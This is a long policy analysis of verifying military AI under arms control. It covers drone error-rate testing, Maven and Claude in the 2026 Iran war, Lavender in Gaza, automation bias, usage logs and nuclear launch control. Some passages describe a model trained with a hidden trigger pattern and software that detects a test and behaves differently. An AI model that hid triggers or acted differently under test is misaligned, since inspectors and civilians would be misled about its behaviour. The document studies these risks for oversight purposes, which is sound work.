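Inspectors with a full copy of the model could calculate its exact output for any image they chose, but not for every possible image. A greyscale picture of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, can take about 10²⁴⁰⁰⁰ forms. Most of these are meaningless noise, but there are still far too many recognisable pictures of buses and tanks to test them all.

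Programmers avoid this problem in ordinary code by reasoning about its rules. If a program is written to disarm the charge after 15 minutes, it will do so whatever the camera records. A trained model has no equivalent rule for identifying tanks. Millions of numbers contribute to each answer, and a number that helps the model recognise caterpillar tracks may also affect how it responds to roofs or shadows. If most tanks in the training photographs stood in mud, the model may have learned to associate mud with tanks, but no number in its file would be labelled "mud".

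An owner could also hide a behaviour deliberately, for example by training the model to label any vehicle a tank when a certain pattern appears in the picture. Inspectors who didn't know the pattern would be very unlikely to find the behaviour by reading the numbers or by testing the drone with ordinary pictures.

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, argue that military AI has no equivalent of the neutron measurements that distinguished the SS-20 missile from the SS-25.

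The comparison is slightly unfair because certifying a drone's choice of targets would demand more than the nuclear treaties did. The neutron test identified an object but did not predict its behaviour, and no inspector under the INF Treaty had to certify that a missile would hit only military targets. But Fujimoto and Benz are right that inspectors cannot measure anything in a trained model that would show what it will attack.

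They suggest instead monitoring, and perhaps limiting, the computing power that armed forces use for AI. They hypothesise that computing power tracks risk more closely in military systems than in AI generally, and call for research to test this. The idea may suit large planning systems, but it would do little about drones, because a model that recognises tanks takes only a few ordinary computers to train.

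### What an error-free test can support

Inspectors who can't predict a model's behaviour from its weights can still measure how often it makes mistakes. Suppose they show a drone 300 civilian vehicles and it attacks none of them. If its true error rate were 1 percent, the probability of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The inspectors can therefore conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that the error rate is below about 1 percent.

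For small error rates, the upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of error-free trials, so inspectors would need about 30,000 trials without a mistake to support a bound of one in 10,000. A single error in 300 trials raises the bound from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent, and inspectors would need to extend the test to about 470 trials, with no further error, to get back to 1 percent.

A small error rate per object can produce a high chance of error per flight, because a searching drone sees many objects. If it passes 200 civilian vehicles in one flight and has a 1 percent chance of mistaking each one for a tank, the chance that it makes at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. If the error rate per vehicle is one in 10,000, the chance of at least one mistake during the flight is about 2 percent. A certificate therefore has to specify whether its error rate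 applies to each object, each flight or each attack.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. A test with 30,000 video frames may show only 50 different vehicles. If the model recognises a bus in one frame, it will probably recognise the same bus in the next, so the effective number of trials is much closer to 50 than to 30,000.

Live trials on this scale are hardly practical for a small drone, since 30,000 flights at 50 a day would take 600 days. Testing with recorded images and simulations is much faster, and the December draft recommended realistic simulations as part of testing. But the people who design these tests can include only the conditions they thought of.

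The Geneva draft prohibited the use of LAWS whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, but it set no error rate that inspectors could use to decide when to stop testing. During the September debate, Singapore said that the legal standard is based on effects expected in advance and does not require perfect prediction. This is a reasonable reading of the law, but the parties would still have to agree on a maximum acceptable error rate.

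### When the battlefield differs from the test range

A test can bound a weapon's error rate only for conditions like those in the test. Suppose a drone has a true error rate of 0.5 percent in summer and 10 percent in snow, and it passes 300 trials held in summer. If a fifth of its encounters in a winter war take place in snow and the rest in summer-like conditions, its overall error rate will be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 10, or 2.4 percent. This is more than twice the bound of about 1 percent that inspectors correctly calculated from the summer trials.

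Inspectors could test each combination of conditions separately, but the number of trials would grow quickly. Five kinds of weather, four kinds of terrain and three levels of light make 60 combinations. With 300 trials for each, inspectors would need 18,000 in total to support a bound of 1 percent in every combination. They would need 1.8 million to support a bound of 1 in 10,000.

Fujimoto and Benz recall a military recognition failure from September 1983, when the Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm. Today's trained models can fail in a similar way when a harmless scene resembles a real threat, though the Soviet system long predated them. If a drone could attack without human approval, no human would be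 there to overrule it before it attacked.

In war, the enemy also changes the conditions on purpose. If soldiers learn that a drone ignores farm vehicles, they may disguise their tanks as farm vehicles. The drone's owner then has a reason to retrain the model to attack things that look like farm vehicles, which would probably make it more dangerous to farmers.

The retrained model would need to be certified again, because the old trials provide little evidence of how it will behave. Inspectors could detect the update by comparing hashes, but they would not learn whether the new version is safer. The December draft recommended reviewing modifications with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. On 3 September, In den Bosch told delegates that he had adopted the term "material" throughout the text because words such as "substantially" were unhelpfully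 ambiguous, according to the United Nations transcript. Neither "significant" nor "material" helps much with a trained model, because a small change to its numbers may have a large effect on its behaviour, and the owner can find out only by testing it again.

A test with recorded images is quick to repeat, so a developer can run it after every update. A developer who does this will tend to keep the changes that improve the score, until the model performs better on the test than it would on the battlefield. Inspectors would therefore have to keep a stock of images that the developer had never seen, and replace them regularly.

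Changed conditions also make incidents harder to resolve. Fujimoto and Benz note that governments usually settle misunderstandings by exchanging evidence until they agree on an explanation, but that AI failures are often hard to explain simply. A certificate could make this worse. If it allows an error rate of 1 percent per attack and a state carries out 500 attacks, about five mistaken attacks would be expected. The state could then deliberately strike a bus and claim it was one of those errors.

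### National legal reviews

The main existing check on a new weapon is the legal review required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. The state that wants the weapon must consider whether it would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The state decides who conducts the review, usually lawyers in its defence ministry or armed forces, and the article does not require it to publish the result.

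Other governments can learn less from a favourable review than they might expect. A weapon might be lawful against ships on the open sea but unlawful in a town, so those governments would need to know which circumstances the lawyers considered and what test results they saw. The reviewers also work for the government that wants the weapon, and a rival has no way to confirm that they are honest.

Some important military powers, including the United States and Türkiye, are not bound by Article 36 because they never joined the Protocol, although the United States reviews its weapons under its own policy. The December draft said that states "should" conduct legal reviews. By the last day, the paragraph on reviews used "must", but Türkiye put on record that each state would conduct them according to its own obligations. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the March session, had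 argued for turning the text into a legally binding instrument.

It is also unclear what a state would have to review. EJIL: Talk! points out that the Geneva characterisation may cover sensors and analysis software that can supply data to an autonomous weapon, even if they are not weapons themselves. These parts might then need an Article 36 review too. If each attack uses a different combination of sensors and programs, lawyers can hardly review every combination in advance.

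The United States also requires a policy review by senior officials, separate from the legal review. As the Congressional Research Service (2026) described it in March, the Pentagon's heads of policy and acquisition and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before the armed forces field it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of "urgent military need", which is when other states would most want reassurance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the Pentagon must also report every year until the end of 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. These reports go to the defence committees of Congress, which can ask questions that a foreign government cannot.

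Reviewers may also be under pressure to work faster. UNODA lists a SIPRI event in March 2026 about how states are changing their procurement processes to adopt military AI more quickly. States also carry out legal reviews and check that a weapon meets its requirements during procurement. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026) proposes making certification one of four pillars of American policy on using autonomous weapons. This might make the Pentagon's checks more consistent, but the Pentagon would still be certifying its own weapons.

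### Shared tests

States could give one another more assurance by agreeing on a common test. They would define what counts as a trial and what counts as an error, choose the conditions, and set a pass mark. Inspectors would bring images or decoys that the owner had not seen, and the owner would supply a drone picked at random from its declared stock. The inspectors would need to see only what the drone tried to attack, so the owner would not have to hand over source code or training data. The test would therefore avoid Türkiye's main objection to disclosure.

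UNIDIR's *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (2026) could be a starting point for tests. It describes realistic situations in which armed forces might use LAWS, with accompanying questions about humanitarian law. UNIDIR ran four workshops based on it for delegates during the final week of talks. To turn the scenarios into tests, engineers would have to add images, weather, decoys and pass marks.

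Owners would worry that the test results might help an enemy. If the results showed that a drone failed mainly in fog, or when tanks carried a certain kind of netting, its opponents would know when to move and what to buy. Inspectors could report only whether the drone had passed, but then they could not tell other governments which conditions made it more likely to fail. An owner could also learn from the test images what inspectors look for.

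An owner could cheat fairly easily unless the test also covered the drone's settings. Suppose a drone attacks an object only if its model is at least 95 percent confident that the object is a tank. The drone will miss many real tanks but rarely attack a bus, so it may pass the test. Before a war, the owner could lower the threshold to 60 percent without changing the model. To prevent this, inspectors would have to include the threshold in the settings they hash, or the owner would have to fix it in hardware.

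Software can also behave differently when it detects a test. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose software detected an official emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test was running. A drone's software might similarly detect that it is on a test bench because its position never changes. Inspectors could make detection harder by testing in flight on an unfamiliar range, but they would get far fewer trials for the same money.

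Some limits depend on facts that no camera can record. A lorry is a lawful target if it carries ammunition and usually an unlawful one if it carries bread, and the two may look the same. This is a practical reason to support the ICRC's request in the September debate to confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC reasoned that such objects are much less likely to be civilian when the weapon strikes than objects that are military only because of their use or location. Objects that are military by nature are also easier to test for, because a tank, for example, can be recognised by its shape. Inspectors could learn a good deal from a shared test of a weapon that attacks only warships at sea, but very little from a test of a drone that hunts supply lorries in a town.

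## AI in intelligence analysis, command and control, and war planning

Many officers now use AI to sort through sources such as intercepted calls, informants' reports and earlier satellite images for information that a drone's camera cannot provide, such as whether a lorry carries ammunition or bread. They also use AI to choose which unit should attack and to compare plans for a whole campaign. Most of this software is decision support, meaning that it analyses information or recommends actions to people and does not itself release a weapon. It can affect thousands of attacks, but inspectors cannot check it by opening a casing or tracing the wires to a bomb release.

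### Sorting intelligence and proposing targets

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded more video than its analysts could watch. In 2022, the satellite company Maxar told CSIS, a think tank, that one analyst would need 85 years to review the images its satellites took in a single day (CSIS, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*). The project's main product is now the Maven Smart System (Maven for short), which the data company Palantir builds.

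In 2024, the version of Maven at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Trained models label objects in satellite images and drone video, and yellow boxes mark possible targets on the user's screen. Analysts are supposed to check the labels. Since late 2024, Maven has also included Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by importance. After an attack, the system can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

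Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report cited by Air Force Times. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. CSIS says the system has improved dramatically since then, but newer accuracy figures don't appear to be public.

### Passing and prioritising orders

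Command and control means deciding what each force should do and sending it orders. Maven now also does part of this. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a detected target, and the software ranks the available aircraft and missile units by how soon they could strike, how far away they are and how much fuel they need. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result in the same program. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that staff used to need eight or nine systems for this and moved detections between them by hand.

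AI can greatly reduce the number of people needed for targeting. CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people at the US 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of an Iraq war cell of more than 2,000.

Software that ranks targets can matter as much as software that proposes them. If a headquarters has 100 approved targets and 40 missiles ready to fire, the order of the list determines which 40 targets are hit today and which 60 wait. If software ranked the list, it may have chosen those 40, even though an officer approved all 100.

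### Comparing and simulating plans

Planning software may be used months before anyone fires a weapon, earlier than the other systems in this section. In March 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, gave Scale AI a contract for Thunderforge, a system meant to help the staffs of the American commands for the Pacific and Europe draft plans and test them in simulations. The Pentagon has published little about how well it works.

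*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), from the US Army Research Laboratory, describes a research prototype that uses a language model to plan military operations. Given a mission, a map and some military doctrine, the model proposed courses of action that a person could accept or ask it to revise. The researchers then played out the plans in a military version of the computer game StarCraft II. The model produced workable plans faster than programs that learned the game by trial and error.

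A game is a weak guide to a real war, and the results of any simulation depend on its assumptions. If a simulation assumes that a certain bridge will survive the first day, plans that use the bridge will score well. A commander who sees only the scores may choose one of those plans without knowing that its score depends on that assumption.

### Maven in the 2026 Iran war

American and Israeli forces attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. With Maven's help, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* notes that AI was already used in targeting, but that the scale and pace appear to be new.

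It is less clear how much of the target selection AI did. According to a Washington Post report quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, Maven with Claude suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. According to DefenseScoop (2026), he did not name the AI systems his command was using.

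Planners had probably prepared many of the targets before the war, so a thousand targets in a day does not mean that officers spent only seconds on each. But former officials are worried about how long operators have to review a target. Steven Feldstein, a former deputy assistant secretary of state, called that period "exceedingly small" in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). He gave no figure, and the Pentagon has not published one.

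On the first day, American cruise missiles hit a girls' school in the city of Minab. A United Nations mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, and other counts range from 156 to at least 175. The building had once belonged to a military base, and American databases still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Journalists have reported several explanations:

- The New York Times reported in March that officials thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, as Klare recounts. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources with the same view.
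- An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but colleagues missed the note because two computer systems were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises.
- Three sources told CNN that officials ignored repeated warnings about outdated intelligence for the sake of "expediency", although the warnings appeared in the targeting software itself. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays their account.
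- Bloomberg's sources said that Maven included the site in its recommendations and that some staff trusted those recommendations too much, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

These explanations are mostly compatible. People failed to correct a record, software may have copied the record into a list of targets, and other people approved the list without checking it. The question of whether a human or an AI made the mistake may therefore have no single answer. The Pentagon had not released its inquiry by late November, nine months after the strike. A foreign inspector would have had to answer the same question with much less access than the American investigators had.

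Central Command, the Pentagon and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises another Bloomberg report. The software can now flag inconsistent intelligence and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian. Officials say it does not select or remove targets by itself. It also can't correct the official databases, so a wrong entry stays until a person fixes it.

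### Lavender in Gaza

The most detailed public account of people approving AI-generated target lists is *'Lavender'*, which the journalist Yuval Abraham published in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. His sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and worked with AI systems that generated targets.

The sources said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. It learned the features of known members from surveillance data and looked for similar features in other people. At its peak, it listed as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The army checked a sample of several hundred by hand, found about 90 percent to be correct, and then allowed officers to use the lists widely. One source said that he spent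 about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The sources said that commanders accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill a junior militant.

The army denied using an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

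Later reporting supports parts of the account. In September 2024, Human Rights Watch, relying partly on a leaked presentation by an Israeli intelligence official, concluded that Lavender uses machine learning to assign suspicion scores. That December, the New York Times found that an order issued on 7 October 2023 had let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike, and that the army had often reviewed targets less carefully than before. Neither established how many people died because of a Lavender score. The figures of 37,000 names and 20 seconds still come mainly from the six officers, who had first-hand knowledge, but nobody outside the army can check their records.

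The dispute also shows that a system's label is weak evidence of how people use it. The same program could be called a database that cross-references sources or a system that identifies militants. The difference would be whether analysts examined each name, which the army and the six officers disagree about.

### When a recommendation amounts to control

Suppose a program lists 37,000 people and a tenth of the entries are wrong. One officer spending 20 seconds on each entry could review the whole list in about 206 hours, or 26 working days. If the officer rejects nobody, all 3,700 wrong entries remain. Spending half an hour on each entry would take 18,500 hours, or 23 working days for a hundred officers. If they check the original intelligence and catch four errors in five, 740 wrong entries remain.

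Both armies use the same program. In the first officer's army, it determines who becomes a target, so the weapons that follow its list are AI-controlled in practice, though not formally. In the other army, the hundred officers make real decisions, although they consider only people the program has selected. An inspector with a full copy of the software could not tell which army it came from.

An attack can depend on AI without AI controlling it. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the AI system Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third lost an arm. The survivor said that they were farm workers on their way home, but the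 US military rejected his claim.

The helicopters might never have fired at that vehicle without Maven, but a soldier with binoculars could also have reported it without controlling the strike. Hepworth and colleagues similarly argue that software that only gives commanders a picture of the battlefield influences their decisions in the same way as any other information.

A better test is whether the person could have rejected the recommendation and could realistically have noticed if it was wrong. The person needs time, evidence from outside the software, and permission to say no. An army could test this by secretly adding false entries to a list and counting how many its officers reject. If they reject only 2 percent, the software is in effect making the decision. The result would apply only to the conditions of the trial, and officers under fire may check less.

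### Experiments on automation bias

Psychologists call the tendency to trust a machine's advice too readily "automation bias". Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some had a computer aid that was usually but not always right. When the aid failed to report an event, those students noticed it about 59 percent of the time, compared with about 97 percent for students without an aid. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice when reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it.

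In a second experiment, published in 2000, the same researchers told some participants that they would have to account for their accuracy or overall performance. Those participants made fewer errors of this kind. Armies could therefore reduce the bias by holding officers responsible for the names they approve and telling them so in advance.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then showed them advice from an AI or a human analyst and let them change their answers. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew more.

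None of these participants was choosing whom to kill. Trained officers may be more careful, but they may also be more tired and under pressure to produce targets. The experiments show that human approval is not automatically an independent check, but a treaty body can't use them to estimate how many errors a particular headquarters lets through.

People also made such mistakes before AI. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up such errors. He thinks the greatest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards.

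### Software, officer and missile under the Geneva definition

Suppose Maven proposes a building, an officer approves it in 20 seconds, and a cruise missile flies to the coordinates. Whether this arrangement is a LAWS depends first on which parts belong to the weapon system. A cruise missile can fly to coordinates from any source, including a paper map, so Maven would probably not have been "functionally integrated" with it, as the December 2025 draft required. But the adopted text requires only that the two operate together, which they arguably do.

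The chain probably still falls outside the characterisation, because the officer's approval is a human intervention and the text sets no minimum time or thought for it. A state that used Lavender as the six officers described could also argue that the approving officer determined the specific target, which is a separate ground for exclusion.

The word "capable" complicates this result. In Maven's demonstrations, the user selects the target, picks the weapon and orders the strike in one program, so the officer's approval is a step in software. If a programmer could remove that step by changing a setting, the combination of software and weapon might already be capable of attacking without a person. A drone with a locked autonomous mode raises the same doubt, but in Maven's case one change could apply to every missile connected to the network.

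### Why there is nothing obvious to count

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that arms control cannot work for a general-purpose technology, because the same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email "with no inspectable change in inventory". They acknowledge that Claude largely wrote that part of their article. The argument is strong for headquarters software, but their general conclusion that AI arms control is hopeless is too broad, since parties can at least count drones.

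Suppose 400 staff at a headquarters use one language model through their ordinary computers. Of these, 250 work on logistics, 100 on legal questions and 50 on targeting, and each makes 20 queries a day. Then 100 people move from logistics to targeting.

| Unit of account | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 1 | 1 |
| Tasks | 3 | 3 |
| Users | 400 | 400 |
| Queries a day | 8,000 | 8,000 |
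| Users working on targeting | 50 | 150 |
| Targeting queries a day | 1,000 | 3,000 |

The headquarters could truthfully declare one system, three, 400 or 8,000 a day, and none of these totals would change if its use of AI for targeting tripled. Counting each drone that had the software installed did reflect a real increase in the force. Counting copies of a model on a server would not, because one copy can serve 50 targeting staff or 150.

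The last two rows do reflect the change, but someone would have to decide the purpose of each person's work and each query. A lawyer who asks whether a building is a hospital is doing legal work and also helping to choose a target. A logistics officer who asks how many missiles a base can fire tomorrow is arguably helping to plan an attack. Queries also range from the spelling of a town's name to a list of every radar station in a country, ranked by importance.

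The location of the software does not help inspectors much either. Maven runs on classified networks, but other armed forces could use rented servers or ordinary office computers, and an inspector who found the model there would learn only that the army has a language model. Central Command's published fact sheets do not list Maven, according to the Washington Examiner. The sheets list ships, aircraft and missiles, so Maven may have been left out because a program with tens of thousands of users does not fit such a list, rather than to conceal it.

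The only direct evidence of what a model did in a particular attack is the record of queries, answers and approvals. Such records are among the most secret a state holds, because they would reveal what it knows about its enemies, how it learned this and whom it intends to attack next. Maven's role in the 2019 attack near al-Baghdadi's compound became public only in 2026.

### Procurement records and computing capacity

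A government that spends billions on a system usually leaves some evidence of it. The ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025. In March 2026, the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, made Maven a program of record, which gives it stable long-term funding. In a memo that DefenseScoop obtained, he wrote that this would give commanders the command and control they need "to fight and win wars". The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network.

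A rival can learn from these documents that the United States uses AI for targeting on a large scale and plans to use more. CSIS estimated that there were roughly 80,000 users, based on a reported figure of 20,000 and Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. But a budget does not show how often officers reject the AI's recommendations, and there is less of this evidence for states that publish less about their spending. A treaty could require every party to report what it buys, but an army can buy a general model for office work and later use it to help choose targets without a new purchase.

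Limiting computing capacity works best for activities that need a lot of it. Training the largest models requires a lot, but companies usually train them for civilian customers, and an army can use the finished model. Running a model requires far less computing capacity than training it. A server with eight good AI chips can realistically generate 3,000 words a second, so it could answer the 8,000 daily queries in about 45 minutes if each answer were 1,000 words long.

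Inspectors who measured a military data centre's power use could not tell whether a server that small was working on fuel deliveries or targets. Simulating millions of versions of a war plan might use enough computing power to attract attention, but so would weather forecasting or aircraft design. A limit on computing could slow the heaviest planning work, but it would also restrict much else that armed forces do with computers.

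### Usage logs

Logs come closest to showing whether officers examine targets before approving strikes. The software officers use to select targets and order strikes can record who saw each recommendation, when they opened the supporting intelligence, and what they decided. If an officer approved 300 targets in an hour, an average of one every 12 seconds, an investigator would have good reason to doubt that he had examined them. The state could give an international body a cryptographic hash of each day's log, as Altmann proposed for records of drone attacks, and reveal selected entries later.

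The times in a log don't reliably show how carefully an officer reviewed a target. An officer who approves a target in ten seconds may have studied it for a week on another system, and one who keeps a file open for 30 minutes may not have been reading it. Investigators would need to interview the officers and see the underlying intelligence, which is what a state most wants to keep secret. They would also have to trust that the state had no second, unlogged system. With drones, they could check the log by comparing the number of recorded attacks with the number of missing drones. They couldn't do the same for a headquarters, because asking a model for targets doesn't use up any equipment.

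States might not keep the records at all. One recommendation at the 2026 summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, was that armed forces document decisions so that others can later establish who was responsible. Ermert (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence* that only 35 of the 80 states represented signed, and that the United States and China did not. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon cut staff who worked on protecting civilians and scrapped a records database.

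Logs are more promising for oversight within a state than for verification between states, because a parliament, a court or a military inspector can have the security clearance to read them, as the Minab inquiry presumably did. Other governments would then have to rely on the domestic body's honesty, much as they do with national legal reviews of weapons.

### Supplier restrictions and the Anthropic dispute

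A company that supplies a model can forbid certain uses in its contract, and might notice violations. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, and its terms prohibited using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. When the two sides renegotiated their July 2025 contract, the Pentagon demanded the right to "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused.

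The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which requires other defence suppliers to remove Claude from the products they use in Pentagon work. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to provide their technology on classified networks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said replacing Claude took a lot of work, but that the department would never again depend on one model.

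A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

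The dispute shows that a supplier can cause real difficulty for a government that rejects its terms, but also that those terms can be narrow. Anthropic's restriction covered weapons that act without people, so it did not prevent Maven's users from asking Claude for targets that an officer would then approve. Reports of Claude's use in Iran describe this kind of targeting. A supplier could write a stricter contract, but its customer would then have a stronger reason to switch to another supplier.

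A treaty could remove that option by making all suppliers impose the same terms. But if a government regards a supplier's power over its model as a security risk, it is unlikely to give foreign suppliers or a treaty body the same power. It might also choose a model that nobody can withdraw. The Chinese military model ChatBIT, which Ermert mentions, is based on Llama, whose weights Meta published for anyone to download. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta has no technical means of stopping someone who has a copy or of learning what they ask the model.

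### Human control of nuclear weapons

The decision to launch nuclear weapons is the strongest exception to the accounting argument. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and only a few people in each can order their use. Drones may carry out thousands of attacks in a month, but no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. A launch is also a distinct act, with orders, codes and crews, so a rule about it doesn't require classifying thousands of queries.

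Governments also have their own reasons to keep people in charge of launch decisions. They already spend heavily on preventing accidental and unauthorised launches, and a state that acted on a false alarm could be destroyed as a result. A promise of human control is therefore more believable for launch decisions than for small drones, where autonomy offers an immediate advantage against jamming.

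Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024 and, according to the White House, affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States, Britain and France had made similar commitments in 2022, but China had not made one before. Russia did not join the Lima statement. At the summit in Spain, Denise Garcia, a member of an expert commission on military AI, called for states to outlaw the use of AI in decisions on nuclear weapons, which would go much further than the Lima statement.

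The Lima statement is a one-sentence political commitment. It does not define human control, and it provides for no declarations, inspections or complaints procedure. Neither country can check whether the other has a program that could pass on a launch order by itself. Inspectors could in principle trace the routes to a missile's launch circuit, as Mittelsteadt proposed for other weapons, but no nuclear state is likely to allow this, because an enemy who understood the circuit might learn how to block a launch.

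A state could also break the promise because it fears that a first strike will kill its leaders and wants a system that can retaliate without them. The Soviet Union built one called Perimeter in the 1980s. By most accounts, it would have passed launch authority to a small crew in a bunker if sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership had failed. The crew still had to act, but software could replace them, and a satellite could not see the change.

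The statement also covers only the decision itself. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to reach its target, and a president may have less than ten minutes to decide how to respond. Suppose a trained model combines the warning data, reports an attack with 99 percent confidence and recommends one of three prepared responses. If the president accepts the recommendation, a human has made the decision, and the United States or China could say that it had honored the statement. The other country could not tell whether the president had seen any evidence apart from the model's report.

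## Rules that do not depend on knowing what controls a weapon

Outsiders can rarely find out how a drone or a headquarters chose a target, so a treaty might instead regulate what they can observe, such as what a weapon attacks, how large it is or what damage it does. But most of the proposed rules would apply only to autonomous weapons, so someone would still have to establish that the weapon was autonomous.

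### Rules about targets

In August 2026, the ICRC proposed adding two rules to the Geneva text. One would prohibit states from developing or using LAWS that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile (the pattern they search for) represents people in some other way. The other would limit the targets of all remaining LAWS to objects that are military by nature. Earlier drafts contained this limit on targets, but the July 2026 draft did not.

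The same month, the UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president jointly called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). The campaign continued after the Review Conference, and the ICRC published *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) on 3 December.

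The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives the legal reasoning. A soldier can become protected within seconds, by being wounded or surrendering, and there is no agreed gesture for surrender. France and Belgium treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. A sensor may have trouble distinguishing a soldier laying down a rifle from one about to raise it. Objects that are military by nature are easier to recognise. For example, a merchant ship is unlikely to match the sonar signature of a military submarine.

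Target rules make the definition somewhat less important. Navies could keep the Phalanx and air forces the Harpy, because these weapons attack missiles, aircraft and radars. The ICRC says that most autonomous weapons in use today have targets of this kind. The two rules also work better together. Suppose a drone's target profile is a motorbike with a rider. Its owner could argue that the drone attacks vehicles, and lawyers could spend years disputing whether the profile "represents" a person. The rule on military objects would prohibit the drone either way, because a motorbike is not military by nature.

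An investigator applying the ban on targeting people to a particular death still has to find out what controlled the weapon. Suppose a drone has killed a soldier in a trench. Pilots lawfully kill soldiers with drones every day, so the attack broke the ban only if software selected him. The wreckage may show that the drone carried a camera and a processor capable of running such software, but it seldom shows whether the software or a pilot chose the target.

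The ban's wording closely follows the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, which covers a similar case that is easier to verify. The Claymore mine sprays steel balls in one direction. The treaty allows soldiers to fire it by hand but not to rig it with a tripwire. The weapon is the same in both cases, but an investigator who finds one in place can see whether a firing cable or a tripwire leads to it. In a drone with two modes, the equivalent of the tripwire is a few lines of code, which the drone's explosion usually destroys.

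Software can also choose a human target without breaking the rule. The ICRC's definition leaves out decision-support systems and weapons that lock onto a target someone has already chosen, so the ban would not apply if an officer approved a name on a list like Lavender's and a guided missile killed that person. *Targeting people* (2019), by the campaign group Article 36, supported a ban on targeting people but stressed that it would not be enough.

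The ban would be easiest to apply to weapons whose owner has declared that they always choose their own targets. If a state declares such a drone for use against radars, and several dive on infantry in an open field with no radar nearby, investigators need only identify the drone and its victims. One such attack might be an error, but a series would be hard to explain as one. Inspectors could also test a declared drone on dummies. A state that wanted to hunt soldiers autonomously would therefore have reason to use drones that also have a manual mode and claim that pilots flew them.

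If a treaty prohibited all drone attacks on people, not just autonomous ones, a body and the remains of a drone would usually be enough to prove a violation. But armies now rely on piloted drones to kill enemy soldiers, and few would give them up to get rid of autonomous ones.

### Limits on visible features

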